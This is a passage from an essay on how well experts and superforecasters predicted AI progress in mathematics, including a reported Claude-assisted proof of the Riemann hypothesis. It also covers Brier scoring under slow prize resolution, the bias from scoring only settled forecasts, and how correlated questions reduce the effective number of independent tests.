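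On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that maintain the software for checking such proofs endorsed this one the next day.

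Other forecasters were no closer than LEAP's experts. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median of December 2035, though the question was stricter, requiring an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The December 2024 ESPAI's median of about 2054 was even further off. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. If so, they had not concluded from the Navier–Stokes result ten weeks earlier that the next problem might be solved soon.

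The panelists' written reasons show what they got wrong. Many who gave low forecasts thought that the problems needed deep new ideas and that language models could only recombine old ones. One mathematician wrote that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Several who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 hint from the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about which problem would be solved and nearly right about when, but a different company solved it.

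The change also went beyond a few famous problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April.

Even so, LEAP's question could resolve to "no" for 2027, because a "yes" requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to report a solution. As some panelists pointed out, the institute awards a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years, and the one prize it has awarded took more than seven years. It could confirm a solution before awarding the money, but it doesn't have to. The Riemann proof also came as 17 million lines of code without a paper to explain it.

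The median forecasts would receive these Brier scores:

| Deadline | Median forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the institute again takes seven years and says nothing in the meantime, the experts will get excellent scores for 2027 and 2030 even though they badly underestimated AI. A few panelists would deserve those scores because they based their low forecasts on the institute's slowness, but the rest would have been right by luck.

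### Why low forecasts fail first

Checking forecasts before their deadlines makes the forecasters look too cautious. A forecast of the highest score any model will reach by 2030 can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030.

Suppose a panel makes 100 such forecasts, half of them too low and half too high. By the end of the first year, AI might have passed 10 of the levels that were too low and none of those that were too high. Someone who counted only the settled forecasts would find 10 underestimates and no overestimates, even though the panel as a whole had no bias.

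This applies to most of the LEAP results above. For example, the median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, which could still turn out to be far too high. The end-of-2025 FrontierMath score, AI Digest's questions and the XPT's benchmark results don't have this problem, because their deadlines had passed. Those forecasts about AI's abilities were too low more often than too high, but by less than the most striking LEAP examples suggest.

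### Many questions, few surprises

The superforecasters in the XPT gave the four AI results chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four were unrelated, the chance of all of them would be:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters' judgment if the four results were independent. But they are closely related. Language models improved faster than expected, and a model that gets better at the competition problems in MATH is likely to get better at Olympiad problems too. In the extreme case, where the other three results always happen if the least likely one does, the chance of all four is the chance of that one, 2.3%. The four results would then count as a single surprise, and even good forecasters are occasionally surprised by something they thought this unlikely.

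Statisticians have a formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth. If there are n questions and the errors on any two have a correlation of ρ, the number is roughly:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the XPT's four AI questions provide about as much evidence about accuracy as 1.4 independent questions. The 32 tasks in the 2016 ESPAI cover more varied skills, so their errors may be less closely related, but even a correlation of 0.2 would make them equivalent to only about 4.4 independent tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help little, because at that correlation a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

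Nobody has measured these correlations for the forecasting errors themselves, so the figures are only illustrations. But Epoch AI notes that the same models tend to do well on all five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, perhaps because the tests partly measure one general ability. Adding respondents doesn't help either, because the 111 people who gave a range for AI companies' revenue were all forecasting the same number.

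A single unexpected development can also cause errors in several surveys. XPT participants underestimated AI progress on the Olympiad, LEAP's experts underestimated it on FrontierMath, and respondents to both LEAP and ESPAI underestimated it on the Millennium Prize Problems. These errors could mostly reflect the arrival of models that can reason through long mathematical arguments, rather than separate failures by different groups of people.

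Organisers can get more independent tests by spreading deadlines over many years and asking about fields that depend on different things. Forecasts about robots, drug trials and electricity use can be wrong for reasons unrelated to language models. Experts would have looked far better than superforecasters if the XPT had asked only about AI, and far worse if it had asked only about climate technology.
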